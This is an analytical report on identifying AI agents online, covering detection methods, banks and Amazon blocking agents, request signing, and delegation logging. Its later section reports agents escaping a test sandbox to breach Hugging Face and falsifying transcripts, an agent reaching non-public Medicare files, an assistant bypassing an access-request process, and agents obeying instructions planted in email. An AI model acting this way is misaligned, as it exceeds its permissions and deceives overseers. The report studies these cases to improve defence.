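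Help Net Security also reports that behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at a consumer brand in 31 days, and that about 82% of them had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. This supports Cequence's case for its own method, but nobody can calculate the method's false-positive rate without the number of genuine customers it blocked.

### Sessions that pass from person to agent and back

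All these counts attribute each visit to one visitor. Lee and Elmore reported in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* (August 2026) that behaviour often shifts from human to agentic and back within a session. Both work at Cloudflare, and their evidence comes from its product Precursor, which uses a script in the page to assess behaviour throughout a visit. In one 24-hour period, Precursor made 206 million assessments across 73,438 sites and domains that Cloudflare serves.

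They don't report what share of sessions switched between a person and an agent, and Precursor's verdicts can't establish it. Suppose Precursor assesses a session ten times, with a 2% chance each time of mistaking a person for an agent. If the mistakes are independent, about 18% of sessions in which a person did everything would appear to include an agent. CHEQ describes customers who sign in and then delegate a task, so handovers do happen, but how often is unknown.

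Suppose the clerk manages her company's phone contract. She signs in to the carrier's site and enters the code from her phone, then leaves her agent to collect three months of bills and compare tariffs. She then comes back and orders a cheaper plan. If the carrier labels the whole session "human", the agent can do anything the clerk can. If the label is "agent", the carrier may refuse her order.

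The carrier could instead follow Cequence's advice and reserve extra checks for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account. It then needn't know whether a person or an agent was using the account earlier in the session. However, the agent must not be able to complete the check alone, and the agents in Cequence's case had already passed multi-factor authentication.

### Amazon and the banks shut agents out

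In autumn 2026, several large companies decided that admitting outside agents was riskier than blocking them. Amazon was the first, blocking Meta's Muse agent on 20 September after Meta refused its request to remove Amazon's store from Muse. Bishop (2026) broke the news for GeekWire in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Shoppers who use Muse now get a warning that an unauthorised agent violates Amazon's conditions of use, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. Amazon can evidently recognise at least some of Muse's visits even though Muse doesn't identify itself. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, which may make its visits easier to recognise.

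In October, major banks also moved to block or limit AI agents acting for customers. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) describes what four of them did, and IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* adds Bank of America, citing the Financial Times. Reuters confirmed on 22 October, citing two people familiar with the matter, that major banks were blocking agents.

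| Company | Restriction | What it still allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents may not sign in with a customer's credentials | Reading some data, such as balances, through services such as Plaid |
| Citi | Outside agents may not sign in or make transactions | Limited reading through approved providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | Planned connections for reading data and doing research |
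| Wells Fargo | No outright block; new terms from 24 November | Agents, at the customer's own risk |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to accounts | Its chief executive wants a person involved when money leaves an account |

There is little public evidence of harm. Axios reported that some agents inside customers' accounts seemed to go beyond their instructions, but according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, no confirmed report shows a customer losing money this way. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents even though a spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue ones on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive told Bloomberg that 10 to 20 times a week the firm stops agents trying to move clients' money. That number is small, but it can't include agents that Schwab failed to recognise.

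Payments can be hard to reverse, so a bank doesn't have to wait for losses before it restricts them. But the banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. The chief economist of the investment company Apollo warned that agents could move customers' savings from accounts paying about 0.1% interest to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is testing its own tool for moving customers' money to where it earns more, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026).

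Amazon has a similar conflict of interest because it offers its own shopping agents. It says the agent that buys from other companies' sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out, which is what it asked of Meta.

### Site owners, agent makers and users

Amazon and the banks want to decide which software may use their sites. A customer's consent doesn't settle this, because the customer can permit an agent that the bank has not approved. Yet a banking source told Reuters that the agent's activity isn't automatically unauthorised if the account holder chose to share the login details.

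In response to the security concerns, Meta says that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them and asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, and that a second agent, Sentinel, approves whatever Muse sends online. These measures do not meet Amazon's demand that Muse identify itself. Agent makers have a reason to hesitate, because an agent that identifies itself is easier to block.

Users want their agents to finish the tasks they give them, but Maynard cites TechCrunch's reporting that users say Yelp, eBay, Zillow, Pizza Hut, Adidas and several airlines have turned their agents away. Some sites refuse agents by policy. Others have defences against resellers' bots that react to any automated purchase, so a shop can lose a sale to a real customer without having decided to refuse agents.

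According to Cequence, 0.2% of agent visits normally ended in a purchase, but 3% did during the holiday deals of 5 to 15 November. At those rates, a shop that refused 100,000 agent visits would lose about 200 purchases in an ordinary period and 3,000 during the deals, minus any that customers then made themselves. Amazon's loss is probably small, since TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* describes shopping through agents as still rare.

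Users may also have to pay for an agent's mistakes. Wells Fargo's new terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, and JPMorgan's will do much the same from January 2027. One early tester of Instinct planted instructions in an email, and the agent followed them. If a stranger's email led an agent to make a payment in this way, the bank could treat the payment as authorised by the customer.

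Letting agents read an account but not act on it reduces that risk, and several banks favour this. It also prevents agents from doing useful tasks such as changing an address or rescheduling a booking. Maynard advises sites to decide separately for each action, leaving product pages open to agents but checking every purchase. Akamai sells tools for this, but the advice fits Cequence's sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% of which only read pages or compared products. Blocking those visits would do little to prevent theft from customers' accounts.

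Even when a bank knows which agent has signed in, it is hard to tell whether the customer asked for a payment. The agent uses the customer's own credentials, and the transfer request looks the same either way.

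## Having agents identify themselves

All the methods so far infer what a visitor is from the traces it leaves. An agent's operator can instead attach an identity to each request for the site to check.

Web Bot Auth is the most developed scheme of this kind for websites. The operator signs requests with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, sets out the details.

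### One signed request

Suppose the maker of the clerk's invoice agent runs it in the cloud, and the agent opens a page on a supplier's portal.

1. The maker creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key at a fixed path on its own website.
2. The agent chooses which parts of the request to sign. It must include the portal's host name or the full address of the page, and the address of the maker's website. The signature also covers the time, an expiry time and a short code that identifies the key.
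3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers: the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address of the maker's website.
4. The portal fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a recent copy.
5. The portal rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If anyone has altered a signed part, the check fails.

The portal may also be unable to finish the check, for example because the maker's website is down. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as neither valid nor forged.

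If an agent signs too little of a request, others can misuse the signature. In one of the draft's examples, the agent signs only the host name and the address of its keys, and the signature lasts just over three hours. Anyone who copied it in that time could attach it to a different request to the same site, such as one that submits a form. They would still need the clerk's login to reach her account, but the request would appear to come from her agent. Agents can prevent most of this by also signing the page's path and the type of request. To protect the contents of a form, they must add a digest, a short code calculated from the contents, and sign that too.

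The portal can also let an impostor in if it stores public keys by their codes alone. An attacker publishes a key on his own website and sends one signed request, so the portal stores the key. He then signs a second request with the same key but gives the address of a well-known company. The portal finds the key, verifies the signature and attributes the request to that company, which cannot notice because the portal never contacts its website. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to store each key together with the address it came from.

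If someone steals the private key, the maker can only remove the matching public key from its website. Portals with a stored copy of the public key will accept the stolen key until they refresh their copy, which could take a day with the settings in the draft's example.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever signed the parts of the request it covers holds the private key matching a public key published at a particular address. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A site can infer the operator if it knows who owns the domain, but a fraudster can register a new domain, publish a key there and produce valid signatures.

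The signature doesn't show that the sender is an AI agent. The draft's definition of an agent includes curl, a simple download program, so the nightly script could sign its requests too.

The portal also can't tell from the signature which user sent the agent or what she asked it to do. If the agent follows hidden instructions in an email and sends the clerk's invoices to a stranger's website, it will sign that request as usual.

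Sometimes the signature identifies only the company that supplied the browser. Lee's *The age of agents* announced Cloudflare's "signed agents" category in August 2025. These agents are directed by end users, comply with Cloudflare's policy, and have their requests signed by their infrastructure or browser platform. The first four were ChatGPT Agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and the browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Many developers can run agents on one browser service, so its signature may cover agents with quite different purposes.

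Separate signatures can help a site recognise both an agent and the remote browser it uses. In an example from Meunier and Major, the agent signs a request and passes it to the browser, which adds a second signature covering the first. The second signature shows that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

### Who signs so far

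The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group for the scheme on 23 October 2025, according to the group history in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth*. The group planned to submit its authentication standard for approval by April 2026. Slides titled *WebBotAuth Charter* record that the group's first meeting showed it had no clear view of the work's scope. On 1 September 2026 the specification was still a draft, newly published as a working-group document. The group intends to make it a standard, but the details may change.

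Companies already use signatures to identify bots and agents. Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*. Not all of the listed bots and agents sign their requests, because Cloudflare also accepts other evidence of identity. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes a similar service, in which Akamai checks signatures before requests reach its customers' websites and each customer decides whether to allow, delay, challenge or block the sender.

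Google signs only some requests from Google-Agent. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google tells sites to keep using network addresses as their main check. The marketplace where attackers used Google-Agent's name would therefore have turned away some genuine requests if it had rejected every unsigned one under that name.

### Why an unsigned request may still come from an agent

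OpenAI's Dots signs its visits only when it runs in the cloud, not when it runs on a customer's own computer. Cloud agents may also leave their visits unsigned, as Maynard reports of Muse and Instinct.

Suppose the portal receives 10,000 visits, 100 of them from agents, and 60 of those agents sign. If the portal treats every unsigned visitor as a person, it will classify about 99.6% of the 9,940 unsigned visits correctly but miss 40 of the 100 agents. Without any signatures, it could treat every visitor as a person and be correct 99% of the time. Meunier and Major say that a site can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature, and that their scheme gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently.

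Signing is harder for agents on laptops. If the maker puts the same private key in every copy of its software, someone will probably extract it and use it to impersonate the agent. If each copy has its own key, every site a user visits can identify her by that key. The maker's server could sign requests for the laptop, but the maker would then learn more about which sites its customers visit.

### An agent's own name in company logs

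An organisation has more control over its own systems, because it can refuse to give an agent access until the agent has an account.

Without an identity of its own, a clerk's agent may use her password or open session, and the mail server records only her name. Descope, a company that sells sign-in software, calls this impersonation. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) contrasts it with delegation, in which every token and log entry identifies the person and the agent separately.

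Giving the agent a powerful shared account creates a different problem. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test in which an assistant was supposed to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. If such an attempt succeeds through a shared account, the log contains that account but not the employee who wanted the access.

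OAuth Token Exchange, an existing standard, can identify both the clerk and her agent in one token. The clerk signs in as usual and receives a token. Her agent has its own account with the company's identity provider, the system that checks sign-ins. The agent sends the provider her token with proof of its own identity, and gets back a new token that names the clerk as the subject and the agent as the actor. If the mail server logs both fields, an analyst can tell the agent's searches from hers.

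Here is what the log might contain when the agent opens an invoice:

| How the agent signs in | Person in the log | Software in the log | What an analyst still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's password or open session | Clerk | At most her browser | Whether an agent was involved |
| Shared service account | None | The shared account | Who asked, and which program used the account |
| Agent's own account | None | The agent | Who asked |
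| Token exchange | Clerk | The agent | What she asked for |

An ordinary OAuth grant can already put an application's identifier beside the user's name. Token exchange is more useful when the agent passes work to other programs, because each program can receive its own token and the record of who acted for whom can extend to all of them.

Block, the payments company behind Goose, has built a similar scheme for its internal services. The scheme distinguishes the user, the software acting for them, and the part of the user's authority that the software may use. The service that receives the request then decides whether the action is allowed at that moment.

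The limits can be very narrow. In Biometric Update's example, an employee asks for permission to view one dashboard, and the workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and a single permitted action. A request for another dashboard needs a new confirmation. For risky actions, the article recommends a confirmation that the agent cannot produce itself, such as a tap on a physical passkey. Otherwise the agent might approve its own request, and the log would wrongly record the approval as the employee's.

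Companies can also attach names to model calls. IDM's *Every AI Request Gets a Name Attached* describes a Cloudflare gateway between a company's staff and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The gateway flags accounts whose spending differs from their past use, such as an agent that normally spends $5 but has a $50 session. An administrator then decides what to do. The gateway gives each agent the separate identity it needs to have its own baseline, but only for calls that pass through it.

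None of this exposes an unregistered agent in the clerk's browser, for which her employer still needs evidence from the laptop.

### A common format for security events

Companies could more easily combine records of agents' actions if every product used the same fields. Iqbal (2025), who works at the security company Zscaler, proposes a common format in *Security Event Framework for AI Systems*. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone may submit to the IETF, and its December 2025 version has an expiry date of 25 June 2026.

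The format has five types of event: discovering an agent, assessing its risk, recording its access to data, enforcing a policy, and tracing how it transforms information. The last type would help an analyst find out, for example, that an agent had read three confidential files before an employee shared its summary outside the company. Each event has separate fields for the user, the agent, the application or device, and how they proved their identity.

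Iqbal tested whether network records could supply these events, using 28 minutes of Zscaler proxy logs from one company. Of the 525 sessions, 57 came from Cursor, an AI code editor outside the company's formal controls. Iqbal reports finding all 57, while the company's existing data-leak prevention tools raised no alert when Cursor sent 56 kilobytes of source code to an outside service.

Cursor was easy to identify because its domain name appeared in the logs. Iqbal also says a person using a browser could not make four requests within one second, but opening an ordinary web page can easily cause more than four. The test shows that existing logs can fill in some of the fields. It provides little evidence of how well the format would work with an unfamiliar home-made agent, and none about error rates at other companies.

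### Marking agents' packets

Nair and Kurup designed their network label so that routers could give agents' traffic priority. A gateway that the company trusts writes a code into a small field in each packet's header. The router compares the connection's duration, speed, direction and packet timing with those expected of an agent. If they don't match, it moves the connection to a queue that it serves after ordinary traffic. The router also caps the total rate of priority traffic, so traffic falsely labelled as an agent's can't take over the whole link.

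In a simulated burst, the design cut agents' average waiting time by 98% compared with a standard priority system, while people's waiting time rose by 12%. The simulation assumed that the router could assess each connection immediately. Most of the benefit came from giving agents a separate queue, which doesn't require checking behaviour.

The check worked less well against impostors that behaved like agents. In a test on a real Linux system, it demoted all 20 impostors whose traffic resembled bulk downloads but missed six that copied the agents' traffic pattern. The researchers generated this traffic themselves, so real impostors could be harder to detect.

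The result of the check may also arrive after the connection has ended. In Nair and Kurup's measurements, half of the agents' connections ended within 0.5 to 3.1 seconds, depending on network delay. If the router relies on a separate collector, a common default is to wait for 15 seconds of inactivity before reporting a finished connection. Nair and Kurup therefore treat the rate cap as a more important safeguard than the check. A signature would be better evidence of identity than behaviour, because an impostor can copy a traffic pattern but would need the private key to forge a signature.

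### Asking for proof that a model took part

Some websites may want to admit agents but exclude scripts that flood them with junk. Signatures don't distinguish the two, so *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes asking the visitor to show that a language model is taking part.

In Xu and Li's main method, the site fills a long story with randomly chosen names and values, then asks a question about it. The site can calculate the answer from the values, but the visitor has to understand the story. For example, a story might describe how several workers exchanged tools and ask who ended up with the hammer. Xu and Li expect a model to answer easily and a simple program to fail. The site must keep its templates secret, because someone who knew them could write a script to answer the questions.

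Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 extra tokens. If a site posed five questions during one task and the errors were independent, an agent with that accuracy would get at least one wrong about 16% of the time, so the site would have to allow second attempts.

A more basic weakness of the method is that a script could send the question to a model, return the answer and carry on with its fixed steps. The script would satisfy Xu and Li's definition for that exchange, because a model's output produced the response, but it wouldn't be an agent in the sense used here. The cost might not deter an attacker. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, answering a question on each of the 414,210 false Google-Agent visits would have cost about $680. A person could also answer the question, so passing doesn't rule out human visitors.

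Xu and Li also tested the passive approach. They recorded 720 visits to shopping pages by 12 people, six kinds of bot and three kinds of agent. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks absent from their training data, which is a harder test than using familiar tasks. However, twelve people are too few to represent a shop's customers, and the site would still be inferring the visitor's identity instead of having the agent declare it.

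### The case for identity and the objections

If operators sign their agents' requests and keep their keys secret, a site can identify those agents with near certainty. The supplier's portal can recognise a familiar agent from its first request, without recording anyone's typing or mouse movements. On the first request, MARK's fingerprint classifier was right only about 60% of the time.

One obvious objection to signing is that it is voluntary. Meunier and Major say that their scheme is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them, and an agent can switch from one address to another. Some operators may also prefer not to sign, because recognition makes their agents easier to block. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes Amazon's complaint that Perplexity's Comet identifies itself as ordinary Chrome.

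Sites can give agents a reason to sign. Maynard recommends that agents gain access through verification. For example, a shop might let signed agents reach the checkout without a CAPTCHA. Srinivasan argues that platforms also have a stronger case under US computer-fraud law if they have put up a technical barrier than if they only have written terms, because courts ask whether someone bypassed such a barrier. However, sites that require signatures everywhere would also shut out people, because their browsers don't sign.

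Another objection, made by Reyzelman (2026) in *Intent, Not Identity*, is that knowing an agent's identity doesn't settle what it should be allowed to do. Loosemore (2026) accepts this in *Know Your Agent* and proposes that a service verify the operator's signature, check that the user's permission covers the exact action, and apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation. The limits work even when an agent doesn't identify itself, so they are more useful than a signature for preventing a disputed payment.

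Sites may also want to know which user is behind an agent. Cloudflare illustrates this with Ezra, an assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client tries to guess a bank password through her, the bank can only ban Ezra, which also shuts out the other three. In November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World identity system, proposed Trusted Agent Delegation, which would offer sites several levels of information about the user. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a "Hashed User ID" lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent.

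Identifying an agent's user by a hash could reduce the user's privacy. A hash is a code calculated from other data, and it can hide a name while still working as a permanent label. If an agent sent the same code to every site, the sites could combine their records of one person. A different code for each site would prevent that kind of tracking and still let a bank ban a password guesser. Meunier and Major warn against signing keys tied to individual people for the same reason, and recommend keys that represent a company, role or program.

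The companies that keep lists of trusted agents could also gain a lot of power. Cloudflare helped write the signing scheme, checks signatures for its customers, and decides which agents qualify for its directory. Because it also protects so many websites, being refused by Cloudflare could matter more to a small developer than being refused by any single shop. Browserbase compares a signed identity to a passport, whose usefulness depends on how many parties accept it. The IETF working group's charter calls for care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

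The scheme doesn't require a central list. Any developer can publish a key, and any site can check it without asking Cloudflare. But many sites will leave the work to a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai, and a valid signature from an unknown domain gives them little reason to trust the agent. A site that makes its own decisions could let a new agent read public pages first and watch how it behaves for a few weeks. Because the agent's address stays the same when its operator changes keys, the agent can build up a good record under that address without anyone else's approval.

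## Intrusions by AI agents and how they were traced

Signing helps a site recognise agents whose makers want them recognised. When an agent breaks into a system, the victim usually has only logs to work from, while the company running the agent or supplying its model holds the records that identify it. AI agents did most or all of the work in three intrusions made public between November 2025 and September 2026.

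### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures hacking skill. The agents running on these models were not supposed to have internet access, but some gained it and entered Hugging Face's internal systems. Most of the times given below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

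| Date (UTC) | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Alert about scanning inside the test network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | | Alert after a server fails. Responders find signs that agents have taken control of it and take it offline |
| 7–8 July | | Tests resume, and agents reach the internet the next day |
| 11 July | Agents obtain internal settings at 04:38 and run their first command at 16:07 | |
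| 13 July | Company cuts off the agents' access | |
| 16 July | Company discloses an intrusion by an AI agent system | |
| 17 July | | Company asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
| 19 July | | Alert about unusual account activity on OpenAI's own systems. Responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Company confirms that it had replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Company concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
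| 21 July | | Company tells the public |

Hugging Face therefore noticed the intrusion within about two days, but nine days passed between the first access and the discovery of whose agents they were.

### What Hugging Face could observe

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The software flagged the intrusion by connecting several alerts, none of which revealed it alone. The agents were active over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that the weekend may have slowed the company's response.

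Hugging Face then ran its own AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator's attack logs from an attacker's. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, so it also didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

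Much of this evidence came from outside the company's network. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline of the agents' actions, which the company rebuilt from their logs on a code sandbox. Dubach notes that the first recovered action dates from 9 July, two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Few victims can expect to find an attacker's own log, and without one Hugging Face would have known much less about what the agents had tried.

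By 16 July the company could say that an autonomous agent framework had run the attack from many short-lived sandboxes. It did not know which model the framework used, or whether it was a commercial service or run privately by the attacker.

The company's records showed that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. This pointed to someone interested in hacking tests, but it did not identify OpenAI. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be mapping out what it could do.

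### What OpenAI could observe

OpenAI had records of the agents' commands and the reasoning they wrote before acting. It gave much of this material to two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

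Hugging Face could not have determined from its own logs how many agents there were or what they planned. Even the agents' written reasoning did not fully establish their motive. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to the exercises, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI had this evidence throughout the attack but did not connect it with Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company's report describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, responders already knew that the agents were using a server as a message board and a route through the network. After the alert on 5 July, incident leaders still did not see why the messages mattered.

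The investigation finally began after an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but responders following up the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone would have been ambiguous, because an outside attacker could have taken over that server. Together with the credentials and the account, it made a strong case. The two companies had been in contact since 17 July, but at that point OpenAI was only asking about its own data and did not know it had anything to compare.

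The operator's records can also be inaccurate. METR's team found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records, but an investigator should still compare an agent's transcript with logs the agent cannot edit.

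METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. The team did not examine OpenAI's investigation or check the claims in its report. The account of who saw which alert, and what they did about it, therefore comes from OpenAI alone. The account is more credible because it is unflattering to OpenAI, but an outsider would need the original alerts to confirm it.

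OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the claim. It also gives no false-alarm rate. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the flagged activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, so frequent false alarms would interrupt a lot of legitimate research.

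### What the word "agent" added

By 16 July, Hugging Face had correctly identified the attacker as an AI agent but still didn't know whom to contact. Its immediate response was to close the route the attacker had used, rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, as it would have done after an intrusion by people. Knowing that the attacker was an AI agent was more useful for the investigation, because it helped explain why there were so many actions and why the company needed software to analyse them.

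Detection did not depend on the label either. Elastic says its existing rules already cover the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack, such as collecting credentials and moving between groups of servers. Elastic sells those rules and matched them to the attack afterwards, so this doesn't show that the resulting alerts would have stood out among a company's daily alerts. But the behaviours are familiar from human intrusions, and a rule can be written to detect them whatever caused them.

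Even a perfect classifier would have labelled some of the traffic "script", because the agents placed a small script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. RITA might have detected the regular interval, but the script contacted Hugging Face's own public site, where frequent connections are normal.

Labelling the traffic at OpenAI as coming from AI agents would have been correct but almost useless, because the test network existed to run agents. The responders on 27 June identified the test that was causing the scanning. This may have reassured them, because a test of hacking skill is expected to produce suspicious activity. They needed a clear limit on what the agents were allowed to reach, and an instruction to stop the test when agents crossed it.

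Learning who operated the software changed the response to the intrusion more than learning what kind of software it was. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement as the work of an unknown attacker. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier instead asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under US computer-crime law.

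### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case took much longer to come to light. Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance programme Medicare, has a public website for Medicare statistics. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending reached non-public files there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. It dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in UTC.

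| Step | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach in a review of old runs | 11 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 84 |
| Services Australia's security team reads the email | 11 September | 85 |
| The team confirms the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 89 |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 98 |

The discovery date comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The tabled documents show that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, Australian time.

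The portal's monitoring appears to have missed the breach. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect it. The tabled correspondence is consistent with this, because the agency's response begins with OpenAI's email and its staff then spent days checking whether the reported weakness was real. The published accounts do not show whether the portal kept adequate logs or raised an alert that nobody read.

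OpenAI's email said that the agent had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. An alert for new files on that server could have detected the test file, whether an agent, a script or a person had created it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

An agent label would have helped little with detection, because the statistics site was public and looking up health spending is a sensible task to give an agent. If 100 agents a day had used the portal, a perfect classifier would have labelled about 8,400 visits before OpenAI's email arrived, nearly all of them harmless. Services Australia could have used a verified signature to identify which company to call, but only after something else had drawn its attention to the visit.

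OpenAI had records of the agent's actions from the start. It found the breach through a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At that scale, a check that wrongly flags just one harmless run in a million would produce thousands of false alerts, so the 54 days before discovery are easier to excuse than the 30 days that followed. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI spent those 30 days "validating and investigating the facts". If OpenAI had told the agency about the breach at the start of that period, and said that the facts were still uncertain, the agency could have started checking its own logs a month sooner.

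OpenAI added to the delay by sending its warning to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The warning went unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email was sent. An agency that depends on outsiders to report such breaches needs an inbox that someone watches constantly, and companies that test agents on the open internet need a more direct contact.

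### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In the campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, people chose the targets and used Claude Code to attack them, whereas no company was deliberately attacking Hugging Face or Medicare. Anthropic described the campaign in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

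Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts involved and notified affected organisations. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work and that people had stepped in at only a few decision points. It could estimate this because both the instructions and the model's actions passed through its service. A target would have seen only the activity that reached its own network.

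Anthropic presented the pace of the requests as evidence of automation. It first announced that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The corrected rate is less useful for spotting similar attacks, because an ordinary browser or scanning script can easily send several requests per second, while thousands per second would stand out at almost any organisation.

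Security researchers, among them Kevin Beaumont, criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can search for in their logs. Without them, a company that Anthropic had not contacted could not check whether it had been a target, and outsiders could not test the attribution to China or the estimate of Claude's share of the work. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold some details, which could identify victims or help the attackers. But OpenAI's later report on Hugging Face, which gives many events to the minute, shows that a company can publish far more about its own agents' activity.

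Detecting that an agent was running would not have helped Anthropic, because almost everyone who uses Claude Code is running one. Anthropic had to work out what particular accounts were doing. A target that recognised an agent would still have had to block the same connections and replace the same passwords. If it could also tell that the agent used Claude, it would have known which company could shut down the accounts running it.

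The main advantage of detection by the provider was that banning the accounts cut off the attackers' use of Claude against every target at once. This works only when attackers depend on a provider. Hugging Face had to consider that its intruder might be running an open model privately, in which case no outside company would have had records to match with Hugging Face's own.
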